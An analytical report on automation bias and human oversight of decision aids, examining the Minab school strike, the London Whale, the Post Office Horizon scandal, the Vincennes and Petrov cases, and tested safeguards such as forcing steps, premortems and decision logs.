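The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and US records still classified the site as a Guard facility. Recent satellite pictures contradicted the records. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, and a 2018 image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. One US analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

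Planners fed the site into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data inputs to help commanders choose targets and coordinate strikes. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. The school came out as a recommended target for the first day, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that nobody has shown that an AI system decided to attack a school. A system that ranks military targets would naturally rank a Guard naval site highly, and the school was wrongly recorded as one. The public does not know how Maven ranked the site or what the people who approved the strike saw on their screens.

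Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not say why. If staff took the lack of a flag to mean the record was current, they made an omission error. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

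*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises the other account, which CNN reported in July. In that account, the Pentagon's target-development platform carried alerts that some records needed checking again, and senior commanders set them aside to move quickly. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, which left fixed sites such as the school near the back of the queue. According to SAN, two of CNN's sources said the decision to go ahead directly contributed to the strike on the school. The commanders in this account overruled a correct warning from an automated system, rather than trusting one too much.

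Both accounts could be true. The alerts may have been attached to records in one system and invisible to people using another, or senior officers may have known about them while junior staff did not. Nobody has reported how many records carried an alert. If most did, the alert would have done little to single out the school.

Haste explains much of what happened in both versions, and some of that haste was avoidable. A building doesn't move, so analysts could have checked it months earlier. Even if each target took one analyst a full day, 200 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a working week. The command's civilian-harm team had also shrunk from ten people to one, and no member of such a team reviewed the site. Officials said it was unclear whether a review would have raised concerns.

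After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies. Such a check was therefore technically possible, though it might still have missed a school that the main database listed as a military site.

The sources also have interests, since Central Command's staff look better if the software was at fault and Palantir looks better if the data was. The investigation report could settle some of this, but in October The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported, citing sources, that officials meant to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. By early July the military had not ordered the full intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike,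 according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Three Democratic senators have asked the inspectors general to investigate both the strike and the ship incident, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*.

### A risk model that gave the wanted answer

In 2012 a unit of JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. Rival traders called Bruno Iksil, a London trader in the unit, the "London Whale" because his positions were so large. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the events from the bank's emails and records in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), so the evidence is much better than for either of the military cases.

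The decision aid was a value at risk (VaR) model, which estimated the loss that the bank should exceed on only 5% of days. In January the unit, called the Chief Investment Office, exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million. Senior executives, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit. At the end of the month the unit switched to a new model, and its VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, although its positions had not become any safer.

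Mistakes probably caused part of the fall. JPMorgan's own task force reported in 2013 that staff copied data by hand into the spreadsheets that ran the new model. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which halved the result and made the market look about half as volatile as it was.

Under the new model, the unit could expand its portfolio of credit derivatives, which grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months.

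Managers had plenty of contrary evidence. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the unit's risk limits and warning levels between January and April, on several measures. In early March another model estimated the worst loss the bank should expect in a thousand years at $6.3 billion. The unit's senior market risk officer wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The close match with the eventual loss was largely luck. That a once-in-a-thousand-years loss arrived within months suggests that even this model understated the risk.

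Self-interest explains these managers' decisions better than automation bias does. People with automation bias would be expected to defer to both models, but the managers accepted one and dismissed the other within about six weeks. The one they accepted, the new VaR model, allowed them to keep their trading positions. It came from the traders' own side of the business, and its lower figure was expected to reduce the capital that the bank had to hold against the trades.

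The explanation is less complete for executives further from the trading desk. They saw a figure well below its limit, which may have reassured them. But emails in January had told senior executives that a new model would soon cut the figure sharply, so they could have asked whether anything besides the calculation had changed.

Keeping the old model might not have prevented the losses. When it showed a breach in January, the bank raised the limit. In May, after most of the damage was done, the bank went back to the old model and restated the unit's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

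### Software believed over staff

From 1999 the British Post Office equipped thousands of branches with Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the company that became part of Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office treated it as the sub-postmaster's debt and often as theft. Sub-postmasters repeatedly told its helpline that the figures were wrong.

Kahn and colleagues' interpretation of the scandal as automation bias fits the people who handled individual cases. An investigator interviewing one sub-postmaster had to weigh a computer record against a denial, which a guilty person might also give. Many sub-postmasters recall being told that nobody else was having problems with Horizon. An investigator who believed that had little reason to doubt the system.

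Automation bias is a weaker explanation higher up in the Post Office, where people could see many complaints together. In 2004 an independent expert in a civil case over the branch at Cleveleys, in Lancashire, reported that the branch's Horizon system was defective. The Post Office settled but carried on with other cases. In 2007 it won a judgment against Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, over a shortfall of about £25,000, and its legal costs of around £321,000 bankrupted him. The Post Office would not have spent that much just to recover £25,000, so it had presumably decided that Horizon's reputation was worth defending.

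Later documents, examined by the public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, show that the Post Office had an interest in defending Horizon. In 2010 staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu discussed a bug that had produced false balances in about 60 branches. Notes of the meeting record a worry that publicity could affect legal cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's data. That year Rod Ismay, a senior finance manager, wrote a paper defending the system. He argued against an independent review, partly because the Post Office would have to disclose it in court, and he thought any sign that it doubted the system would halt its prosecutions.

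People with automation bias don't check a system because it doesn't occur to them that it might be wrong. Ismay had considered a check and could describe the consequences of finding a problem. He may have sincerely believed that Horizon worked, and many of his colleagues probably did. But declining to test a belief because the test might go badly is different from taking a mental shortcut, and better staff training in how software fails would not have fixed it.

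In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had known about bugs and not told the courts. Convicted sub-postmasters did not learn of this advice until late 2020. In the inquiry's first volume, published in July 2025, Williams concluded that a number of senior and junior employees knew or should have known that the original Horizon system could make errors. He wrote that the Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

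Kahn and colleagues themselves quote a researcher who calls the affair a gross failure of management rather than of technology. Both explanations probably apply. Bias made it easy to believe the software in the early years, and by about 2010 the organisation had won so many convictions on Horizon's evidence that it had strong reasons not to find out whether it was wrong.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's most advanced combat system, which tracked the aircraft and recorded what it did. The crew believed it was an F-14 fighter coming down to attack. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, which compared the ship's tapes with what the crew had reported:

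| | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing, about 12,000 feet when the captain fired | Descending, 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Identification signal | Civilian code | Military code linked to F-14s |

The captain, Will Rogers, did not decide against Aegis, although the case often serves as an example of people overruling a machine that was right. Kahn and colleagues discuss Aegis under the heading "a bias towards the human". The system had not labelled the aircraft an airliner, and the large screens in front of Rogers did not show its height. The height was on a small display at the operators' consoles, so he relied on men calling out what they read. He had no way to know that the readings he heard differed from those on the console. The Vincennes crew passed on their own mistake as if it were the machine's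 reading, whereas staff on the Chinese ship had passed on a machine's mistake as if it were their own work.

The crew also trusted one misleading output. The investigators concluded that an operator had left the cursor of his identification equipment on Bandar Abbas airport, which the airliner had just departed and which military aircraft also used. The equipment therefore probably picked up a signal from a military plane on the ground. Once the crew had heard "F-14", they seem to have interpreted the other figures to fit that identification. Fogarty's team called this "scenario fulfilment" and thought stress had distorted what people saw.

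A crew member called out to Captain Rogers that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and he acknowledged it. Others checked a timetable but could not match the aircraft to a flight, partly because it had left late. The commander of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate, concluded that the aircraft was not a threat.

Rogers had about seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and his decision to fire, and his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats throughout. He also knew that the frigate USS Stark had failed to defend itself against an Iraqi jet the year before. Thirty-seven sailors died, and the Stark's captain lost his career. An officer in Rogers's place had good reason to think waiting was the more dangerous mistake. Automation could have saved the airliner if someone had read the correct height aloud, but trusting the equipment more in general would also have meant trusting the false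 military code more.

### Petrov and the false alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet Union's early-warning centre when the computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Keating writes that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors, but Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the satellites to give a false alarm.

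In later interviews, Stanislav Petrov gave several reasons for judging the 1983 missile warning to be false. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, because the five reported would leave the Soviet Union able to strike back. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it, and ground radar showed nothing. He also described a gut feeling, which people tend to emphasize when they retell the story.

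The reasoning holds up without the gut feeling. Suppose that even in that tense autumn the chance of an American attack on a given night was 1 in 10,000, that the satellites would certainly detect one, and that a new system gave a false alarm one night in 100. Over 10,000 nights there would be about 100 false alarms and one true one, so an alarm would mean roughly a 1% chance of attack. If only one real attack in 20 would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms usually look small, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,000. These numbers are guesses, but the conclusion would be the same even if they were quite different.

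Petrov relied on the system appropriately, giving its alarm as much weight as its record justified. He was in a far better position than most leaders because he knew the equipment and had ground radar as a second, independent source. An officer who reasoned the same way during a real attack would have made an equally good decision, though people would not have admired him for it. Petrov's superiors might also have waited for the radar, so it is unclear how much depended on him.

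### How the cases were chosen

Petrov and the ship are near misses, and the other four are famous because they ended in ruin or death. Nobody writes a history of the afternoon when a finance director noticed that a valuation model had last year's exchange rate in it. A collection of failures therefore can't tell a leader how often trusting an aid goes wrong, or whether overruling it is safer. Suppose somebody had a complete record of 1,000 decisions:

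| | Decisions | Disasters | Share that ended in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader followed the aid | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Leader overruled the aid | 100 | 5 | 5% |

In this invented record, overruling the aid was two and a half times as risky as trusting it. Most readers of a book about the disasters would conclude that trust was the main danger, because leaders had trusted the aid in 18 of them and overruled it in 5. Even the full table would not prove that overruling caused the harm, since leaders may overrule aids mostly in hard cases. For Minab, the missing figures would include how many outdated records planners caught before the strikes and how many they would have caught working by hand.

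On the day of the strike, the analyst's 2019 note about the Minab site was a remark in a separate system, though it stands out in hindsight. The controlled comparison between West Point cadets and civilians is a better guide to how often people follow wrong advice, but it used a much simpler task.

A single case can still disprove a general claim. People approved the strike at Minab, which is a counterexample to the common view that AI advice is safe as long as a person approves the final decision. Cases can also reveal a way to fail that no experimenter had thought to test, such as an analyst using AI to put a chatbot's finding into a trusted format.

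The cause that investigators find also depends on what records they can get. At JPMorgan and the Post Office they had emails, memos and sworn testimony, and what first looked like misplaced faith in a model turned out to be largely people protecting their positions. Explanations of the ship and Minab cases still rely mostly on anonymous sources, who find it easier to say that a colleague trusted the machine too much than that the colleague was ambitious or afraid of a superior.

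## Which safeguards reduce overreliance?

Safeguards against automation bias are meant for leaders who want the right answer but might miss it. They would not have stopped the JPMorgan managers, who had their own reasons to like the lower risk figure. Psychologists have carefully tested several safeguards, but mostly on students and online workers making small decisions. The safeguards that consultants recommend to boards have been tested far less.

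Results from online workers may not apply to people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon's crowd-work site, who earn more by finishing faster. All four that found no bias used experts doing tasks from their own field. People who over-rely less have less to gain from a safeguard, so safeguards may help executives less than these experiments suggest. But boards often judge matters well outside their own field, which makes them more like the crowd workers.

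### Before the advice arrives

The simplest safeguard is for executives to write down their own answer before looking at the model's. People who see a figure first tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring, and afterwards they can't tell what they would have thought without it. Psychologists call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think before they can accept advice.

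In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested forcing steps in an experiment with 199 online workers. Each worker looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some workers saw the advice and the reasons for it straight away. Others had to answer first, wait for the advice, or ask for it.

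| | No AI | AI with reasons | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the number of right answers on the questions where the AI was wrong, though people without any AI still did much better on those. Over all the questions, the steps made almost no difference to accuracy, because workers with a forcing step also turned down a little more good advice. By subtraction, they were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, against about 72% for workers who saw its advice at once.

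If those figures hold, a forcing step raises accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. That threshold is rough because the five-point gap could be due to chance. The step is worthwhile at a lower error rate if following bad advice does more harm than ignoring good advice, as it may in an acquisition.

The workers rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who liked and trusted their system more did worse when it was wrong, so a company that chooses the AI tool its staff prefer may pick the one that lets the most errors through.

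Newer tests are less encouraging. In an experiment described in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients were likely to be violent. The steps were least effective for people who don't enjoy hard thinking.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied tasks closer to office work in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Their 214 online participants reviewed plans and drafts that an AI model had written for tasks such as analysing product reviews, and three of the five plans contained a planted error. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if an important step changed or failed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

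The people who examined assumptions missed the fewest errors and the "what if" group missed the most, but neither group differed clearly from the people who did nothing extra. In the paper's adjusted analysis, however, people who examined assumptions gave less accurate feedback than those who did nothing extra. Participants rated doing both as the most helpful, though it did not clearly improve their accuracy.

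There is no good test of whether executives rely less on a model when they first write down a private forecast. Everyone in the Nvidia experiment did this, so we can't tell whether it limited ChatGPT's influence. The step takes a few minutes, and its most reliable benefit is probably a record of how far the advice moved each person.

A leader can also find out beforehand what share of similar projects succeeded, known as the base rate. *The case for behavioral strategy* (Lovallo and Sibony, 2010) recommends collecting at least six comparable cases. Its example is Colonel Kalev Sepp, who in 2004 worked alone for 36 hours to assemble a list of 53 past counterinsurgency campaigns, with their strategies and outcomes, to help the US military in Iraq.

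The evidence for using base rates is stronger than for most of these safeguards, because the historical range would have served the finance chiefs better than their own forecasts did. But base rates can mislead if the past cases are chosen badly. A team that wants to launch a product will remember the launches that worked, so someone outside the team should choose the cases, preferably before seeing the forecast.

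### Reasons, error rates and rival answers

Executives often ask for the reasoning behind a model's recommendation. Reasons make people more likely to agree, but a model can also produce reasons for its wrong answers, and those may be just as convincing. Suppose a model is right on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A manager follows 42 of its right answers and 24 of its wrong ones. She rejects the other 16 wrong answers, so 58 of her decisions are correct. If the model adds reasons, she follows 48 right answers and 30 wrong ones. She now agrees with it 78 times instead of 66, but still makes 58 correct decisions.

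On average, explanations seem to make little difference to how well people and AI perform together. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Vicente and Matute (2026) in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found no significant effect. Earlier experiments found an exception when explanations make an answer easy to check.

An acquisition paper could cite, for each figure, the page of the target's accounts it came from, so that a director can check it in two minutes. This doesn't work for claims such as "the two cultures are a good fit", however much supporting text the paper includes.

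A model could also report how sure it is. Ibrahim and colleagues would like language models to convey their uncertainty, but they note that the models can't yet do so reliably. A measured error rate is a safer guide where one exists, and how it is worded matters. Vicente and Matute had 175 students classify tissue samples by their main colour with help from an AI system that made systematic errors. They told some students that the system was wrong 20% of the time, others that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest nothing. Students who were told about the 20% error rate were less likely to follow the system's wrong suggestions and picked up less of its bias when they later worked alone.

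In a second experiment, a general warning that AI systems make mistakes also helped. In a third, however, people who had read the warning still made more errors than people with no AI. The task was easy to do unaided, so the students had little to gain from help. A warning is easy to add, but boards should expect little benefit from it.

Decision aids can also show the case for more than one answer. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises current aids, even those with forcing steps, for explaining only the machine's own choice. It proposes helping people test their own hypotheses instead. Ghosh and colleagues report that, in earlier research, explanations comparing the AI's choice with a plausible alternative reduced overreliance. An executive can roughly approximate this by asking a chatbot for the best argument for the option it rejected. However, both arguments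 will share any mistake the model makes about the market, so a rival case from another person is more useful.

### Flags and recommendations

A decision aid can point out that something needs attention without recommending what to do about it. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared this kind of help with recommendations among about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, an AI tool showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it only alerted them that the moment was critical, and in the rest they played without help.

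Players who were shown the best move did better on that move, but then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. Players who got only a flag at the critical moment improved less on that move but played better afterwards. For expert players, flags gave more than 70% of the benefit of being shown the move. Weaker players needed more explicit help.

This is some of the best evidence on highly skilled people. However, the AI's advice in the chess games was highly accurate, so the experiment measured what people lose by relying on good advice and did not test whether they would catch bad advice.

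*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which participants read eight summaries of calls to a crisis hotline and decided whether to send medical help or the police. The AI advising them was biased against Black and Muslim men. When it recommended an action, both clinicians and non-experts made decisions with the same bias. When it only flagged a risk of violence, they kept to their own unbiased judgement.

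A chair could apply this by circulating the forecasts and break-even figures first and holding back the recommendation until directors have formed a view. This takes longer and is a bad idea when there are only minutes to act. Flags also do nothing to prevent omission errors.

### Arguing against the plan

Once a board has a recommendation, it can ask one member to argue against it. This is meant to make objecting part of someone's job, so that it takes no courage. It takes a few hours of one person's time, but an assigned critic may not be very persuasive. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a person who really disagreed prompted more original thinking in a group than one playing devil's advocate. Lovallo and Sibony warn that it is easy to stage a debate about a decision the chief executive has already made. They know of one company that has outsiders challenge its business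 units' plans every year.

Ordinary discussion among colleagues may help as well, but the Nvidia study's single share price is weak evidence for it.

Psychologist Gary Klein developed the premortem to get objections from everyone on a team at once. After the team hears the plan, the leader announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. In an ordinary critique people ask what might go wrong, but in a premortem they ask what "did" go wrong (Klein, 2007, *Performing a Project Premortem*). In one military project, a team member who had said nothing until the premortem pointed out that the software would run badly on the laptops used in the field.

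Klein supported the premortem with a 1989 finding that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for it by 30%. Collins went back to the original research for *The premortem* and found that people had come up with about 30% more reasons, but the researchers had not judged whether the reasons were good.

Collins describes an experiment by Veinott and colleagues that tested premortems, in which people imagine that a plan has failed. The 178 students in the experiment assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or only cons. But after the students had thought of fixes, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Lower confidence is an improvement only in people who were too confident, and a team may regain its confidence by writing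 down fixes without making its plan safer.

In the other study, Gallop and Bischoff (2016) tested 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, who were much closer to the people who sit in project reviews. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams ran a premortem and the others used ordinary brainstorming. A panel that didn't know which method each team had used was more likely to rate the premortem teams' risks as both creative and plausible. Those teams were also better at finding the rare, serious problems that people had missed in the real project the scenario was based on.

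There is decent evidence that an hour-long premortem helps teams find more risks, but nobody has shown that it changes what boards decide. With AI-drafted plans, it probably matters whether the team does the premortem before reading a chatbot's list of risks, because a team that reads the list first may not look for others, like the mechanics who saw the shortened fault trees.

### Scoring the parts before the whole

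A board that discusses an acquisition as a whole forms an impression in the first few minutes and interprets everything it hears afterward based on that impression. Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony designed the mediating assessments protocol to prevent this, and describe it in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* in MIT Sloan Management Review. Kahneman said in an interview carried by the NZ Herald that one of the protocol's main purposes is "to delay intuition".

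The decision-makers first agree on a few important questions, such as the likely savings from a merger or the quality of the other company's managers. The deal team then scores each question using only the evidence on that question. At the meeting, directors consider each score in turn, first individually and then together. Nobody gives an overall opinion until the board has seen all the scores side by side, unless there is a fact that would end the deal, such as fraud.

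In 1956, while working for the Israeli army, Kahneman replaced interviewers' overall impressions of recruits with separate scores on six traits. The simple average of the scores predicted performance better than the old impressions had. An overall impression formed after the scoring was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best.

The protocol adds little work, since deal teams already write a chapter on each question and only have to add a score. The only evidence for it so far is the opinions of people who use it. Members of one venture capital firm said it saved time and led to a few better investments. Kahneman and his co-authors expect that measuring its effects will take years.

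They also advise against giving the scores fixed weights, because executives dislike losing room for intuition. That is probably true, but the evidence on formulas is against this advice. At one of Yu and Kuncel's two companies, the plain sum of the experts' scores clearly beat their overall ratings. A board could use a formula and still leave room for intuition by calculating the average as well and asking anyone who votes against it to give a reason.

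The protocol offers some protection against a fluent AI-written paper, because a director has to find the evidence on supplier risk to score it and can't rely on the paper's general tone. But if one chatbot wrote all the chapters, the scores are less independent than they look. Boards without time for the full method can use a 12-question checklist that Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony wrote earlier for reviewing a team's recommendation, which helps to show whether the team considered alternatives.

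### The study of 1,048 decisions

Arguments for methods like these often rely on Lovallo and Sibony's finding that process matters more than analysis. In their survey, managers reported how far they had applied each of 17 practices in 1,048 major decisions, including acquisitions, new products and large capital projects. Eight practices concerned analysis, such as building a detailed financial model. The other nine concerned process, such as openly discussing major uncertainties or hearing views that contradicted the senior leader's.

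Lovallo and Sibony found that process accounted for 53% of the differences in results that their study could explain, analysis for 8%, and features of the industry and company for the remaining 39%. They concluded that process mattered more than analysis "by a factor of six". Among the 673 decisions with figures for return on investment, the quarter with the best process returned 6.9 percentage points more than the quarter with the worst. For analysis, the gap was 5.3 points.

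The returns suggest a much smaller advantage for process than the factor of six does. One reason may be that process and analysis go together. Almost no decision with a very strong process had very poor analysis, so their effects are hard to separate. The three percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of only what the statistics could explain, and the article does not report how much that was.

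A larger problem is that the managers rated both the process and the outcome. Someone whose acquisition went well is likely to remember an open debate, and someone whose acquisition failed may remember that nobody listened. Lovallo and Sibony tried to limit this "halo effect" by having managers list several decisions before choosing one, and by asking about results only at the end. But the managers still knew how the decision had turned out when they described the process.

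Sibony was also a director at McKinsey, which sells advice on how to make decisions. The finding may still be true, and it fits the experiments on structured scoring, but it is weak evidence for any particular practice and very weak evidence for spending less on analysis.

### Accountability and training

People may check an aid more carefully if they expect to be held accountable. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held some participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, and those participants made fewer omission and commission errors. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a similar experiment with professional pilots, in which holding them accountable made no significant difference. However, pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked more and made fewer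 errors. Those pilots may have been more careful to begin with, so a company can't assume that announcing a review will make people feel accountable in the same way.

The timing of accountability and its audience seem to matter. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, a master's thesis (Wilkins, 2019), cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock of research on accountability between people. The benefits were mostly greatest when people knew before deciding that they would have to explain their decisions, but did not know the audience. People who know what the audience wants can prepare that instead. Wilkins points out that executives usually know their audience well. A chair could approximate these conditions by naming the reviewer only after the decision, and by asking what the executive checked rather than whether the decision succeeded. An executive who expects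 to answer only for the result has more reason to use the model as an excuse.

Training has reduced commission errors, in which people follow an aid's wrong instructions. Skitka trained 144 students in different ways before they flew a simulated aircraft with an aid that gave six wrong instructions. Students told only that they could check the aid's instructions followed 3.84 of the wrong ones on average. Those told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. A third group, taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, followed 2.59. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect. No version of the training reduced omission errors, in which people miss problems that the aid fails to report.

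Explaining the bias to students cut their commission errors by about a third in a test taken minutes later, but they still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. Results from medical training are also mixed. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, mental health professionals who had learned about common thinking errors made better diagnoses in written cases of bipolar disorder in children, while medical students who had learned forcing strategies made as many errors as before. West Point's training may also have helped the cadets whom Kahn and colleagues tested, but no experiment has isolated its effect.

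### Labels and records

The case of the Chinese ship is a reason to mark which parts of a report came from a chatbot, and adding such a label to a board paper takes little effort. There is little direct evidence on how these labels affect readers. A bare "AI-generated" label might even raise their trust, since the executives in Keding and Meissner's study gave AI advice more weight than human advice. A more useful label would state what the model received and what a person checked, for example "market size from a chatbot, compared with two trade reports". The cadets paid attention to whether an adviser had been tested, so at least some readers would use that information.

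The last safeguard is a log of what people thought before seeing the model's advice, what the model advised, what they chose and what happened. The log should help because it gives people feedback. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers when they had both money at stake and immediate results, but a board has to wait much longer to see how its decisions turn out.

Checking the forecasts inside each big decision is more useful than recording whether the decision succeeded, because there are more forecasts and they come due sooner. Ten decisions marked as successes or failures would provide very little evidence. If each of the ten decision papers contains eight forecasts, such as first-quarter sales or the price of steel in June, the board has 80 to check. If each forecast gives a range that should contain the truth 80% of the time, a well-calibrated model would get about 64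 right, give or take four. A model that gets 50 right is overconfident, and the board can know that within a year. The evidence is weaker if one recession spoiled many of the forecasts together.

The firm should also log rejected proposals and check later whether a competitor succeeded with the same idea. Otherwise it will learn only about the proposals that the model rated too highly.

### The launch decision again

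No board would do all of this for every choice. Lovallo and Sibony would reserve the effort for rare, very large decisions and for repeated ones that shape a company's strategy, such as research budgets. The product launch, which could gain 100 million or lose 50 million, is large enough to justify a short version of this process.

In a hypothetical case, an AI model drafts a board paper that compares launching with staying out, puts the chance of high demand at 0.5, and recommends a launch worth 25 million. Before anyone sees the paper, the chair asks each director for the probability that the firm will sell more than 200,000 units in two years. Their answers average 0.3. An analyst outside the launch team looks up 24 similar launches and finds that 6 did that well, a base rate of 0.25. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.45.

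The chair circulates the paper, and the directors hold a premortem. One of them writes that the product failed because nobody had put it on a shelf to see whether shoppers would buy it. That brings in an option the paper had left out, the shop trial with its 80% hit rate and 20% false-alarm rate, at a cost of 5 million. The table shows the expected value of each option in millions, for each estimate of the chance of high demand:

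| Option | 0.25 (base rate) | 0.3 (directors) | 0.5 (AI model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Launch now | −12.5 | −5 | +25 |
| Trial first, launch after a yes | +7.5 | +12 | +30 |

The trial is the best option under all three estimates and for any probability between about 0.17 and 0.58, so the board doesn't have to decide whether the model or the directors are right.

If the directors had read the paper first and moved their estimate halfway to its figure, they would have put the chance at 0.4. Launching would then have looked 10 million better than staying out, the only alternative they were given. If the true chance was 0.3, launching at once would have left the firm 17 million worse off on average than running the trial.

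The steps took a few hours of the directors' time and a day or two of the analyst's. They would have helped little if nobody had thought of the trial. The directors could perhaps have got the same idea by asking the AI model what its paper had left out. The chair logs all three estimates and the date when the firm will know its two-year sales.

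## Who is responsible for a decision made on a model's advice?

A log of who thought what lets a company learn from its forecasts, but it also lets the company decide whom to reward and whom to blame. People expect this, which affects how they treat a model's advice long before anything goes wrong. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that remedies for overreliance mostly address how individuals think or what information they get, and often overlook the conditions in which they decide. Those conditions include pay and the law.

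### Paid to agree

Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam ran a laboratory experiment on how managers reward people who use an algorithm. Each decision-maker received an AI recommendation and could follow it or choose differently. Managers then set the decision-maker's bonus. Some managers saw all the recommendations, some saw only one, and some saw none.

According to the press release, distributed by ResponseSource, managers paid people less for departing from the algorithm's recommendation, even when their own knowledge had led to a better decision. In response, decision-makers followed the algorithm against their own judgement and made worse decisions. *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*, a blog post on the research, adds that managers were especially likely to penalise people when a departure ended badly. The press release doesn't give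 the number of participants or the size of the penalties. It also concludes that "many organisations" over-rely on AI, which a laboratory experiment can't establish.

Even a moderate penalty for wrongly overruling a model can lead a sensible employee to follow advice she thinks is wrong. Suppose a firm pays a buyer a bonus of 10,000 if a purchase turns out well. If it turns out badly, she gets 6,000 if she followed the model, because anyone would have done the same, but nothing if she overruled it. She is 60% sure that the model is wrong about a supplier. Overruling it earns her 6,000 on average (0.6 × 10,000), while following it earns her 7,600 (0.4 × 10,000 + 0.6 × 6,000). She will overrule the model only if she is more than 71% sure that it is wrong, although the firm would want her to do so whenever she is more than 50% sure. The incentive in the experiment was stronger, because people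 could lose money by departing from the advice even when they were right.

Managers may have a decent reason for paying people this way. They see the recommendation and the result but not what the decision-maker knew, and people who overrule algorithms are often mistaken. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* examined judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. When they overrode an algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. A court that punished every override would probably make better decisions on average, but it would also deter the judges who override well. A company with few comparable decisions can't easily find out which of its decision-makers those are.

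Judges also seem to respond to the protection from blame that a recommendation gives them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 40%. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed a recommendation can point to it instead of taking the blame alone. Albright studied professionals making decisions with real consequences, so this is better evidence about leaders than most laboratory work.

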